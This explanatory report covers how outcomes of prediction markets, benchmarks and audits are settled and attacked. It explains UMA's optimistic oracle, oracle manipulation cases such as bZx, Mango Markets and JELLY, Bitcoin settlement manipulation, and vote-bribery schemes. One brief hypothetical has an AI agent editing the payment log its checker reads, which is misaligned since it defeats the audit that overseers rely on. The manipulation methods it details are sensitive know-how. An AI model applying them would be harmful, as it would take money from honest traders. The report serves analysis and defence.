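# AI-enabled attacks on the sources that settle forecasts and evaluations

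## How are forecasts, benchmarks and audits settled, and where can that go wrong?

Before a bet can have a winner or a forecast can be scored, someone has to decide what happened. This decision, called the resolution, sets the official outcome. The resolver who makes it may be a person, a committee, a group of voting token holders or an AI system. The resolver normally uses a resolution source, which is a record named in advance, such as a map, weather station readings, a news report or a dataset. Tests of AI systems and automated checks of records are settled in much the same way, when a person or a program compares a record with a rule and declares a result.

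The record can be wrong, and people with money or reputation at stake may want it to be. Prediction markets show the problem most plainly because their payouts depend on the record. They sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 62 cents implies a chance of roughly 62%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) puts the 2025 trading volume of Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, at more than $33 billion. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, that every dollar a winner collects comes from a losing trader or from a fund set aside before trading began. A false resolution therefore transfers money from traders who were right to traders who were wrong.

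### From the wording to the payout

A hypothetical prediction market might be titled "Will the river gauge at Northbridge read 4 metres or more on 1 March?" Traders see the title first, but the rules below it determine how the bet is settled. On Polymarket, these rules cover the resolution source, an end date and the handling of edge cases. For the gauge, the source might be the hourly table on a water agency's website. The gauge could fail during the flood, or the agency could publish 4.02 metres that evening and correct it to 3.97 a week later, so whoever writes the rules has to choose in advance which figure counts.

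Trading then runs until the answer is clear. After 1 March the resolver reads the table and declares Yes or No. Most venues allow objections before the outcome becomes final, and after that each winning share pays $1. Polymarket's contracts also allow a split result, in which each share pays 50 cents, for questions that nobody can answer. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, distinguishes resolution, which selects the outcome, from settlement, which makes the payout enforceable against the locked money, and redemption, when a holder collects. An attacker who wants a false payout needs to corrupt only the resolution, because the contracts normally carry out the rest automatically.

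Platforms differ in who resolves their questions. At Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange in the United States, an internal operations team checks outcomes against sources fixed in advance, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. Kota says this arrangement is fast and makes accountability clear, but requires trusting one company. Polymarket relies on outsiders who put up deposits they can lose.

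Resolution can go wrong even without an attacker. Rahman and colleagues collected cases from Polymarket in which the wording failed. In one, traders disputed whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit when he appeared in a single-breasted jacket with patch chest pockets and matching trousers. Another market, on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility, had no usable source because each government gave its own account and no neutral party could visit the site. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that the market stalled in June 2026 over the word "permanent", because the contract required a permanent peace and the two sides had reached an interim agreement. When the wording is loose, the resolver has to choose how to interpret it, and an interested party can try to influence that choice.

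Polymarket can also publish clarifications after trading has begun, though it promises that these cannot change the fundamental intent of a question. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications covering 1,350 questions. Most were published after the request for an answer had been made but before anyone had proposed one. A trader who misses a clarification holds a bet on slightly different terms from the ones they read.

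### The optimistic oracle behind Polymarket

Polymarket runs its bets through blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out automatically. These programs can't look up facts about the outside world, such as a river level, so they need an oracle, which is any mechanism that supplies them with those facts.

Polymarket uses a price oracle, a service that reports an asset's market price, to settle bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over a set period. Chainlink provides the price as an average over a short window. "Up" wins if the average at the end of the period is at least as high as the average at the start. The same observations always give the same result, and there is no dispute process, so Polymarket would pay out on a distorted price.

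Other questions go to UMA, a blockchain project that runs an "optimistic oracle", which accepts a proposed answer backed by a deposit unless someone disputes it in time. In the Northbridge case, someone proposes "Yes" after 1 March and puts down a deposit, typically $750. For two hours, anyone may object by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the contract accepts "Yes" without ever checking the river gauge, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward. Polymarket warns that a proposer who answers wrongly or too early loses the whole deposit. A successful objector receives part of it, which gives people a reason to check proposals.

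An objection opens a replacement request, someone proposes an answer again, and a second waiting period runs. The dispute over the original proposal still goes to a vote, but the result doesn't affect the market, which settles according to the replacement request. The security firm OpenZeppelin described this rule in a July 2026 audit of UMA's newest contracts for Polymarket.

If someone objects a second time, UMA's token holders decide the market. They first debate the answer for a day or two on UMA's Discord server, then vote over two more days. UMA says voters submit secret votes on the first day and reveal them on the second, so that lazy voters cannot copy and dishonest ones find it harder to coordinate. To win, an answer needs 65% of all staked tokens, which are tokens that holders have locked up to vote. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a description of the voting system, also lists a minimum of 5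 million tokens per vote. A vote that misses either threshold moves to the next round. *DVM 2.0* also describes a penalty of about 0.1% of a voter's stake for each wrong or missed vote, with the proceeds shared among voters on the winning side. A vote counts as wrong if it differs from the majority, because the contract has no other way to check the answer. The design therefore relies on each voter expecting the others to vote for what really happened. The disputed route takes four to six days in all.

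Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to let only approved addresses propose answers in a given market, though its help pages still say anyone can propose one. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) lists the entry requirement as at least five proposals in the previous six months with 95% accuracy. The list grew from 37 addresses to 177 by November, and anyone could still dispute proposals. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% compared with August, but this is UMA's own before-and-after comparison, with no control group. Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, also has discretion over the list, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*.

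Nechepurenko reconstructed how often each path occurs, using blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. The data contain 184,148 requests for an answer, 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about one dispute per hundred proposals (1.006%). Of these disputes, 253 (roughly one per 630 proposals) were on reopened requests, the stage at which a token vote can decide the market. For these cases, the median time from the second dispute to the final answer was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the contract version. UMA's figures for its whole system look similar. Its *The Economics of Truth* (2025) reports that 98.6% of resolutions had no dispute, and its current documentation reports that 99.8% had no escalation.

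On the newest contracts, the first proposal matched the final outcome more than 99.7% of the time between September and November 2025. This is not an accuracy rate, because an undisputed false proposal becomes the final outcome and so counts as a match. Nechepurenko explicitly declines to call the figure an unconditional accuracy estimate. A low dispute rate could mean that nearly all proposals were correct, or that some false ones went undisputed because nobody checked them. Finding out which would require an independent check of the outcomes against what actually happened.

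The same records show how few parties do the proposing. One address made 66% of the proposals on the newest contracts in September 2025 and 45% in November. Disputing was more spread out, with 64 disputes from 39 addresses in November. (One person can control several addresses, so the true concentration could be higher.)

### Benchmarks and audits have the same parts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its answer key holds the correct answers, and its grader, which may be an ordinary program or another AI model, turns a system's output into a score. An automated audit is a check of records or behaviour done mainly by software or an AI model. Suppose a company lets AI agents pay its invoices. A log lists every payment, and a checker compares the log with the list of approved suppliers and gives a verdict of pass or fail. If an agent can edit the log, a checker that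 works correctly may still pass a fraudulent payment.

| | Bet or forecast question | Benchmark | Automated audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs deciding | Did the event happen? | Did the AI system answer correctly? | Did the conduct follow the rules? |
| Criteria | Resolution rules | Task instructions and marking rules | Policy or legal standard |
| Record | Resolution source | Output and answer key | Log |
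| Who or what reads it | Resolver | Grader | Checker |
| Room for objection | Challenge period | Later corrections, if any | Appeal or human review, if any |
| Result | Official outcome and payout | Score | Verdict |

The main practical difference is in the row on objections. A trader who stands to lose money from a false outcome has a reason to contest it before the deadline, while few people have as direct a reason to contest a benchmark score.

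Results from one column can also be used in another. Kota tested language models as resolvers on 1,189 questions from KalshiBench, a benchmark built from old Kalshi markets. The benchmark's answer key is the list of outcomes that Kalshi declared. If Kalshi's staff misjudged a market, Kalshi paid the wrong traders, and the benchmark now marks correct answers to that question as wrong.

Kota's test also depends on the distinction between a resolver, who has to establish whether a past event occurred, and a forecaster, who gives a probability beforehand. The usual measure for forecasters is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the Northbridge flood an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the official outcome is Yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64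 if it is No. The score uses the official outcome even if that outcome is wrong about whether the river reached 4 metres.

### Five points of attack

The most direct way to win the Northbridge bet dishonestly is to change the event itself. The operator of an upstream dam could release enough water to push the river past 4 metres. The official outcome would then be true, with no error by the gauge, the agency or the resolver. Match-fixing in sport works the same way, and better record-keeping does not prevent it.

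An attacker who can't control a river's level can tamper with the gauge so that it gives a false reading. Another option is to falsify the report of an accurate reading, by altering the agency's table or the news story that the rules rely on. An unapproved edit to a war map has already figured in bets on the fighting in Ukraine. A false reading and a false report look alike to the resolver, but they need different defences. A second gauge nearby would expose a false reading, while detecting an altered table requires comparing it with the agency's original data.

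Attackers can also target the resolver. Staff can take bribes, an AI resolver can misread its evidence, and large token holders have faced accusations of voting for the outcome they had bet on. With an optimistic oracle, a false answer may stand if nobody objects within two hours. Less visible people also have power over the process. OpenZeppelin's audit lists administrators who can upgrade UMA's contracts and managers who can change the deposit, the waiting period or the approved proposers for a single request. OpenZeppelin assumed that all of them act in good faith, so its audit provides no evidence of what would happen if one did not.

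All of these attacks target the official outcome. The remaining target is whoever makes the forecast, whether a trader, a pollster, or a retrieval-augmented forecaster (a language model that searches for news and then states a probability). False news about heavy rain upstream might raise the price of "Yes" from 30 to 50 cents without changing the river's level or the agency's table.

A market that Rahman and colleagues followed in October 2024 shows how differently prices and outcomes behave. HBO had announced a documentary about the identity of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, and a market on whom the film would name drew $44 million in trading over five days. Fakes appeared almost immediately, including a partly redacted email supposedly from an HBO executive, a message from a long-dormant account whose owner claimed to have been interviewed, and a convincing set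 of closing credits. None of them materially affected prices, but an accurate CNN report that ruled out three of the suspects did. The film then named Peter Todd, who was not among the 15 names the market originally offered.

Rahman and colleagues take this as a case of traders filtering out false signals. But it is only one heavily watched market, with signals sorted into true and false in hindsight, and traders in a thinly traded market might have done worse. Even a fake that fooled traders could not have changed whom the film named. An attacker who corrupts the resolution can hold shares until the market settles and collect $1 for each without persuading any traders, while one who plants false news has to sell while others still believe it.

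### When an attack pays

For someone who cares only about money, an attack on the outcome is worth attempting when

gain × chance of success > cost of corruption + expected penalty.

The gain is how much more the attacker receives from the false outcome than from the true one. The cost of corruption is what the attacker must spend or risk to make a source or resolver give a false answer. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss, such as a fine, a prison term or a lost career. With $100,000 to gain, a 20% chance of success, $5,000 in costs and a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine, the expected gain is $20,000 and the costs plus the expected penalty are $10,000, so the attack pays. If the costs doubled and the fine tripled, that $10,000 would rise to $25,000 and the attack would no longer pay.

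UMA built its system on a version of this comparison. In an older description of the design, UMA conceded that "any on-chain oracle can be corrupted" for a price, and it tries to keep that price above the profit. The main deterrent is a fall in the token's value. Voters who withdraw their stake must wait a week to get it back, and UMA argues that the token would lose much of its value in that week if a vote had visibly contradicted the facts. The penalty for a single wrong vote is small by comparison, about $1,000 on a stake worth $1 million. However, UMA acknowledges that its guarantee may fail if bribing the holders of half the participating tokens costs much less than buying those tokens.

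The $750 deposit on a proposal is an even smaller barrier. An attacker who stands to gain $100,000 would recover it on average if the chance that nobody objects is just 0.75%, ignoring penalties and any difficulty in getting approval to propose. Large markets are protected mostly by the attention of people with money on the other side. That protection should be weakest in small markets, where the prize is also smaller.

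The size of a market is a poor guide to what an attacker could gain. Nechepurenko warns against treating the total money at stake, the deposit and one participant's private profit as interchangeable, and no single trader stood to win the $345 million in the Iran market. Bets elsewhere can also raise the gain above anything visible on the venue itself. For benchmarks and audits, the gain is harder to estimate because it consists of sales, reputation or an avoided sanction, and there is often no deposit.

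Capable AI affects several of these terms. It makes false reports cheaper to produce and lets one person attack many small targets, so a low chance of success on each matters less. It also makes checking cheaper: Kota cites an AI resolver from UMA that costs about half a cent per question and is around 90% accurate.

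## How have price oracles in crypto markets been manipulated?

Market prices are convenient resolution sources because they are public and exact, a program can read them in a fraction of a second, and there is no wording to dispute. But trading changes them, and anyone with enough money can move the price of a token that few people trade.

The largest thefts of this kind have hit lending contracts. Suppose a token normally trades at $1 and a contract lends up to half the market value of whatever a customer deposits. A customer who deposits 10 million tokens can borrow $5 million. But if the market is so thin that $2 million of purchases raises the price to $5, the contract values the same deposit at $50 million and lends $25 million. The borrower doesn't repay the loan. When the buying stops, the price falls back to $1, leaving the lenders with tokens worth at most $10 million for the $25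 million they lent.

That contract's code worked as its programmers intended. The purchases set the price of only the last few tokens sold, but the contract valued all 10 million at that price. The attacker's gain therefore depends on how much the contract can lend, and it can far exceed the cost of corruption, which depends on how thin the market is.

Chainlink, which supplies price data to many of these contracts, distinguishes this problem from a broken oracle. In its explainer *market manipulation vs oracle exploits*, it notes that an oracle can operate "without issue" while someone manipulates the market it reads. Chainlink has a commercial interest in this distinction, but it is valid. Better oracle security would not have protected the lenders in the example, because the oracle reported the actual market price.

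### bZx and borrowed money

Two attacks in February 2020, three days apart, made the method widely known. They hit bZx, a lending and margin-trading service on the Ethereum blockchain, and took a little under $1 million in total. Both relied on a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is void, so the lender takes almost no risk. Lenders therefore ask for no collateral, which meant that an attacker no longer had to be rich.

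The second attack, worth roughly $630,000, is the clearer example of price manipulation. bZx took its price for sUSD, a token designed to stay at $1, from exchanges where little of it traded. The attacker's purchases more than doubled that price, and bZx then lent ether against sUSD at the inflated value. The first attack, worth about $350,000, also distorted a thin market, but bZx said a check in its code that should have blocked the trade had failed to run. A much larger loss that September, around $8 million, came from a coding error that let someone duplicate tokens, not from price manipulation, and bZx recovered the money.

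### Mango Markets and the Eisenberg case

Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, had its own thinly traded token, MNGO. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg drove the price of MNGO up more than tenfold in under an hour, partly by trading with himself. He held MNGO perpetuals, contracts that track an asset's price and have no expiry date. Their value rose with the token, and he used them as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other users' crypto.

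At trial, Eisenberg's lawyers said he had "risked 13 million of his own dollars" to make the $110 million, according to Cryptonewz's *DeFi Trader Eisenberg 'Wasn't Borrowing, He Was Stealing,' Prosecutor Says* (2024). They meant this as a defence, since a trader who can lose money looks less like a thief. Public figures for how much an attacker risks in such an attack are rare, and here the proceeds were more than eight times the amount risked. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* recounts that Eisenberg gave back $67 million in a settlement with the token holders who governed Mango.

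Eisenberg admitted what he had done but called it a legal trading strategy, so the criminal case was about whether his actions broke the law. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set aside all three verdicts, for two different reasons.

The first was geography. The defence had argued that no act in the scheme took place in the Southern District of New York, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Subramanian agreed that New York was the wrong venue for the two commodities charges and vacated those convictions. The ruling did not clear Eisenberg of manipulation, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department could still prosecute him again on both charges.

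Subramanian went further on the wire fraud charge and acquitted Eisenberg. Fraud requires a false statement or something equivalent, and the judge found none. Mango had no terms of service. Nothing at trial showed that pressing a button marked "borrow" committed a user to repaying, and in the judge's view the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". Subramanian also rejected the government's argument that Eisenberg had implied his collateral was valuable by borrowing against it, writing that "he didn't represent anything untrue" because the platform had measured the collateral itself.

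Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal in a brief dated 22 December 2025, described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they had repaid. They also argue that fraud doesn't require a written contract. In their view, the blockchain setting changes nothing, because banks also use computer programs to approve loans, and the people who ran Mango could pause or alter its program and did so after the attack. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Eisenberg has been serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him over Mango.

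The acquittal only partly supported the idea that "code is law", meaning that whatever a blockchain program allows is permitted, though supporters of the idea took it as a victory. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the court let Mango's design define what users could expect on Mango itself, but judged the trades on outside exchanges that moved the price of MNGO by their effect on the wider market.

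The platform measured the collateral's current price, which Eisenberg had just created and which collapsed when he stopped buying. The acquittal's weakest point is that it treated this price as the collateral's actual value. It is debatable whether his conduct was a lie, because he said nothing to anyone about the price. Deliberately creating a false price is closer to the ordinary meaning of manipulation, which was one of the charges the court vacated over venue. A jury thought the attack criminal, but the law remains unsettled more than four years later, so the expected penalty for a similar attack is uncertain.

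### JELLY, where the operators overruled the price

The people running Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetuals, refused to accept its oracle's price for JELLY, a small joke token. On 26 March 2025 a trader opened a short position of about $4 million in JELLY, betting that it would fall, and other accounts linked to the same trader bet that it would rise. The short position then ran out of collateral, and a pool of users' money that backs the exchange automatically took it over. Heavy buying on outside markets, whose prices the oracle read, pushed JELLY to several times its earlier price, and the pool's paper loss passed $10 million.

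Hyperliquid's validators, who operate its blockchain, voted to delist the contract. They closed every position at $0.0095, about the price at which the trader had opened the short, although the oracle's price was then around $0.05. The pool gained roughly $700,000, and the trader seems to have lost money. The foundation that supports Hyperliquid promised to compensate other users who had bet on a rise, except for accounts it had flagged.

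The validators' vote defeated the attack, but it replaced the agreed source with a price chosen after everyone could see who would gain from it. The vote also rescued their own exchange's pool. The validators could use the same power to cancel a genuine price rise that hurt the pool, and traders could not know in advance which rises they would honour.

### Where the $400 million figure comes from

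Writers often say that oracle manipulation cost crypto lenders and exchanges more than $400 million in 41 attacks in 2022. Kota repeats the figure to show what is at stake when oracles fail. It appears to come from an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces payments on blockchains. The Daily Hodl (2023) reported the total as $386.2 million in March 2023, when the estimate was new. *Oracle Failures in DeFi*, by the security firm QuillAudits, gives $403.2 million. Both report exactly 41 attacks, so they probably use the same list, and a later revision of the amounts probably explains the $17 million difference.

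Chainalysis's estimate covers thefts from decentralised finance (DeFi), or financial services run by blockchain contracts. In the attacks it described, someone inflates the price of a token with few buyers, often using a flash loan, and then exchanges the token for something more stable. Its leading example, the Mango attack, makes up more than a quarter of the total. The Daily Hodl put the Mango theft at $100 million, which suggests that the estimate does not subtract the $67 million that was returned.

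Other lists define oracle attacks differently. A 2022 tally published by AMBCrypto attributes only $54 million to "oracle issue" hacks and separately lists a $116 million market manipulation in October that, from its description, can only be Mango. Counting Mango, where the oracle correctly reported a manipulated price, as an oracle failure would more than triple the tally's total for oracle attacks. None of these figures covers false outcomes in prediction markets, so the $400 million doesn't measure how often bets settle wrongly.

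### Bitcoin bets that settle every five minutes

Prediction markets have the same weakness when they settle on the price of an asset. A bet can make even a tiny, brief price movement valuable, so even Bitcoin, which has one of the deepest markets in crypto, could be a target. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket opened trading in a five-minute version of its "Up" or "Down" contracts on Bitcoin, with a new contract beginning every five minutes. The median change in Bitcoin's price over five minutes was 0.066%, or $66 on a price of $100,000. In a close contract, a difference of a few dollars can decide who gets paid.

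*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a paper from Stanford and Singapore Management University, looked for traders who were supplying those few dollars themselves. It combined Polymarket's public blockchain records with every Bitcoin trade on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. At the time, Polymarket settled the contract on single readings of a Chainlink price drawn from many exchanges, but Binance's price stayed within about 0.025% of it. The main sample runs from July 2025, before Polymarket had any such contracts, to 8 April 2026, and includes 16,073 five-minute contracts.

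The reasoning starts from a trader who already holds the bet and buys or sells Bitcoin just before the contract settles. This trader has no new information about Bitcoin's value, so the effect on the price should fade after settlement. The trades should also cluster in contracts that could still go either way, where a small push can change the result. A trader acting on real news would cause a lasting change in the price and would have no reason to care how close a Polymarket bet was.

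The data fit the first account. Dai and colleagues measured net order flow, the gap between the dollars spent by eager buyers and those received by eager sellers. After the contract launched, net order flow in the last ten seconds of the five-minute period, relative to earlier in the same period, rose by 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in close contracts, the roughly 6% that traders still priced between 40 and 60 cents, as in the others. About a tenth of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, and about a quarter did in the close contracts. There was no such reversal before the launch.

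The paper then picks out the contracts most likely to have been affected. For each one, it divides the net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical level earlier in the same five minutes. In the top tenth, 1,613 contracts, the final burst was at least 16 times the typical level, and the paper calls these manipulated. They fell disproportionately at weekends and at night in Europe and America, when a given sum moves Bitcoin's price most. In some of them, Polymarket's traders had given one side a chance of 90% or more with ten seconds left. When the burst went against that favourite, it lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such favourites in normal contracts.

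That comparison is less conclusive than it looks. A very large order tends to move the price in its own direction whatever the motive, so contracts chosen for their large final orders were bound to contain more upsets. The paper's best reply is that hedging, the most plausible innocent motive, fits the trades poorly. A dealer who has sold many "Up" shares might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. But when one side is nearly certain to win, small changes in Bitcoin's price hardly affect the value of the shares, so there is little risk to offset. A dealer would also probably buy gradually as the risk built up, whereas the buying came in a single burst at the end.

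The estimate of who profited needs more caution. Dai and colleagues label 821 of some 243,000 wallets as manipulators and find that these made $8.2 million in the manipulated contracts while roughly breaking even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the same contracts. But the label was given to wallets that made at least $2,000 across five or more manipulated contracts, so the group was certain to show a large profit. Traders who were merely lucky in those contracts would also be expected to break even elsewhere. Dai and colleagues accept that luck or unrelated information could put a wallet on the list. They also leave out trading fees. The $8.2 million is best read as the profit of the biggest winners, some of whom were probably manipulating the price.

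Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make a prediction market more accurate, because a distorted price offers easy profits to better-informed traders. Their argument is about manipulating the price of the bet. With the Bitcoin contract, the manipulator changes the outcome, so the well-informed trader on the other side loses. In the study's model, Bitcoin's own price also becomes less informative, because some of the last trades before each close reflect a bet on Polymarket rather than information about Bitcoin.

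None of this needs advanced AI. An ordinary trading program can place a large order ten seconds before a deadline that everyone knows.

### Averaging the price

Manipulators of the five-minute contract had to distort the price at only one instant. Dai and colleagues identify two ways to make this harder. A longer contract gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so fewer contracts end close enough to that price for a manipulator to change the result. Contracts could also settle on the average price over a window of time.

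Settling a contract on an average price makes a brief push less effective. Suppose a contract opened with Bitcoin at $100,000, and the price is now steady at $99,990, so "Down" is winning by $10. If the contract settles on the final price, someone holding "Up" must raise that price by $10 to change the result. If it settles on the average of the last 60 seconds, a $10 push lasting ten seconds raises the average by only a sixth as much, about $1.67, so a ten-second push would have to be $60.

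The cost of moving the price rises faster than the size of the move. If each coin bought lifts the price by $1 and the price later falls all the way back, buying ten coins lifts it by $10, and the buyer overpays by about $5 a coin, or $50 in total. Buying 60 coins lifts it by $60, and the buyer overpays by about $30 a coin, or $1,800 in total. The manipulator could spend less by keeping the price $10 higher for the whole minute. If that meant paying the $50 again every ten seconds, it would cost $300, still six times as much as paying it once, and the buying would have to start before anyone knew whether the contract's outcome would be close.

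Trading in Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled on the same Chainlink price as the five-minute one, suggests that longer contracts are less prone to manipulation. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the extra order flow at its closing times was about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and the price did not reverse afterwards. The fifteen-minute contract was the most heavily traded of its kind in those months, so a lack of money at stake does not explain the difference.

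Polymarket then tested the second remedy. The first version of the study appeared on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg covered it in mid-July. On 30 July Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on averages. It began on 7 August with a 30-second window for the five-minute contract and lengthened the window to 60 seconds a week later. The study compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule.

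| | 12 Feb–8 Apr 2026 | 20 May–6 Aug 2026 | 14 Aug–31 Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | Single reading | Single reading | 60-second average |
| Extra order flow in last 10 seconds, against 2025 baseline | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Jump in close contracts, relative to others | 3.9 times | 3.3 times | No detectable difference |
| Defeats of a 90% favourite when a burst went against it | 34.2% | 27.1% | 2.5% |
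| Defeats of a 90% favourite in normal contracts | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Upsets would be expected to fall, because an average dampens any late order, honest or not. (For the last column, favourites also had to be identified 60 seconds before the close instead of ten.) The third row of figures is the strongest evidence in the study that much of the extra trading in close contracts had been manipulation. That trading disappeared when it stopped being profitable, whereas traders with a genuine reason to buy Bitcoin at that moment would have gone on buying under the new rule.

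Manipulators' profits also fell after the change. In the 79 days before it, the 921 wallets identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated contracts. Only 323 of them were still trading afterward, and they made $8,000 in such contracts. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since lucky winners seldom repeat their results, and the wallets' owners may have moved to new ones. A search for manipulators who had adapted by spreading their orders over the full minute found no concentration of such trading in close contracts.

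Averaging prices over a longer window does not always raise the cost of manipulation in proportion. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) examines time-weighted average prices calculated on a blockchain from trades on exchanges that run there. It describes an attack confined to a single block, the batch in which a blockchain records transactions. This attack costs less than distorting the price over many blocks, which people had assumed was necessary and would cost more in proportion to the window. A simple average is vulnerable because one extreme reading can shift it as far as a long run of mildly wrong ones. Polymarket's average uses Chainlink prices gathered from many large exchanges, where an extreme reading should be much harder to produce, so the result does not apply to it directly.

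Averaging a price over time makes it slower to reflect real changes. Suppose a lending contract values a token at its average price over the past hour, and bad news cuts the market price from $1.00 to 60 cents. Ten minutes later, the average is still about 93 cents. A contract that lends 80% of a deposit's value would then lend about 75 cents against a token worth 60 cents, so a borrower could profit by keeping the loan and abandoning the deposit, as they could if someone had manipulated the price. Averaging over a shorter period would reflect the drop sooner but would make the average cheaper to manipulate.

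An out-of-date price is less of a problem for a bet than for a loan, because the bet's rules can define the outcome as an average price. CME Group, the American futures exchange, already settles its hourly event contracts on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Traders who expect the final price to count can lose as a result. For example, a contract might open with Bitcoin at $100,000. If the price is $99,990 for the first 50 seconds of the final minute and then jumps to $100,040 for the last ten without any manipulation, the 60-second average is about $99,998. "Down" wins, even though Bitcoin finished $40 above its starting price.

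## Can a vote on the outcome be captured?

Averaging works for Bitcoin bets because they settle on a number, but a bet on whether two governments have reached a deal, or whether a jacket counts as part of a suit, gives no numbers to average. If Polymarket traders dispute the proposed answer to such a question twice, holders of UMA's token vote on it. Anyone can buy the token, including people who have bet on the outcome.

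### Paying voters to agree

UMA rewards voters for agreeing with each other. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who cannot communicate often pick the same answer if one stands out. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* gives this as the theory behind its token vote, in which the truth should be the answer that stands out.

Suppose the river at Northbridge stayed below 4 metres, so the true answer is "No", and each voter on the winning side earns $10. The first two rows below show a voter's choices, and the third adds a bribe.

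| Your vote | Most others vote "No" | Most others vote "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (true) | $10 | $0 |
| "Yes" (false) | $0 | $10 |
| "Yes", with a bribe on offer | $11 | $10 |

Without the bribe, each voter should vote the way they expect the others to vote. Everyone voting "No", the honest answer, is therefore stable, but so is everyone voting "Yes". The truth affects the result only because voters expect each other to be guided by it.

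Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, pointed out in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) that a program that counts votes can receive the same data whether the majority is honest or bribed. If 80% of voters choose B, the truth may be B and an attacker may have bribed the other 20% to vote for A, or the truth may be A and the attacker may have bribed the 80% to vote for B.

### A bribe the attacker may never pay

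The bribe in the table comes from *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), in which Buterin credits the idea to Andrew Miller. P is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. In the Northbridge case, the attacker promises to pay $11 to each person who votes "Yes", but only if "Yes" loses.

A voter who thinks "No" will win now does better voting "Yes" for $11 than "No" for $10. A voter who thinks "Yes" will win would vote "Yes" anyway. "Yes" is therefore the better choice whatever a voter expects the others to do, and if everyone reasons this way, "Yes" wins and the attacker pays nothing.

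The argument assumes that voters care only about their earnings from this one vote and trust the attacker to pay, which means the attacker must have enough money to pay all of them if the plan fails. Buterin accepts that altruism may protect real systems, and notes that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived. Secret voting gives limited protection because UMA's voters reveal their votes on the second day, when a briber could see whom to pay.

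Buterin discusses a fix from the developer Paul Sztorc, which makes voters put down large deposits and takes more from the losing side the closer the vote is. In a vote split almost evenly, the losers would forfeit everything, so a bribe would have to exceed the whole deposit. UMA's penalty is far smaller, at about 0.1% of a voter's stake. UMA relies mainly on the value of the token, which the table leaves out. A small voter can ignore that value because one small vote hardly affects the price, but the largest holders, with millions of tokens, have both the most power over a vote and the most to lose from a scandal.

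### Splitting the token

Augur, a prediction market that launched on Ethereum in 2018, handles its most heavily contested disputes differently, by splitting into separate versions, one for each possible answer. Token holders must move their tokens into one version and cannot move them back. Someone who forces through a false answer ends up with tokens in a version that honest traders have little reason to use.

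Buterin had set out the logic of such a split three years earlier. In his sketch, voters settle most questions by majority, but their deposits stay frozen for an hour afterwards. During that hour, anyone can challenge the result by putting down a much larger deposit, around 50 times the normal reward. The system then divides in two. Each half treats a different answer as correct, rewards the voters who gave it and penalises the rest. If users abandon the half that accepted the false answer, the challenger profits at the expense of the dishonest voters, who would have done better to vote honestly.

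This moves the final decision from the token holders to everyone who might use the token in future. It works only if those people can tell which version is true and prefer it, and if honest participants have more money than the attackers. The first condition is reasonable for a river level, but much less so for a badly worded question, because honest users could disagree about which version to keep. Buterin warned that people can't make such a choice for every question, so he kept the split for emergencies.

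Splitting would also be difficult for Polymarket because the dollars that traders have bet can't be split along with the token. Somebody would have to decide which version of UMA controlled the payout, and whoever made that choice would effectively decide how the market resolved. Buterin recognised that, in general, splitting requires the voting system to control nothing of value outside itself.

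### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, UMA's voters faced the unusually clear question of whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal by the end of the month. Polymarket traders had bet about $7 million on it. Someone proposed "Yes" although nobody had signed a deal. (The two governments signed one on 30 April.) Polymarket published a clarification that "Yes" was premature because there was no mutual agreement. The dispute went to a token vote, "Yes" won anyway, and Polymarket finalised the result on 25 March, six days before the deadline.

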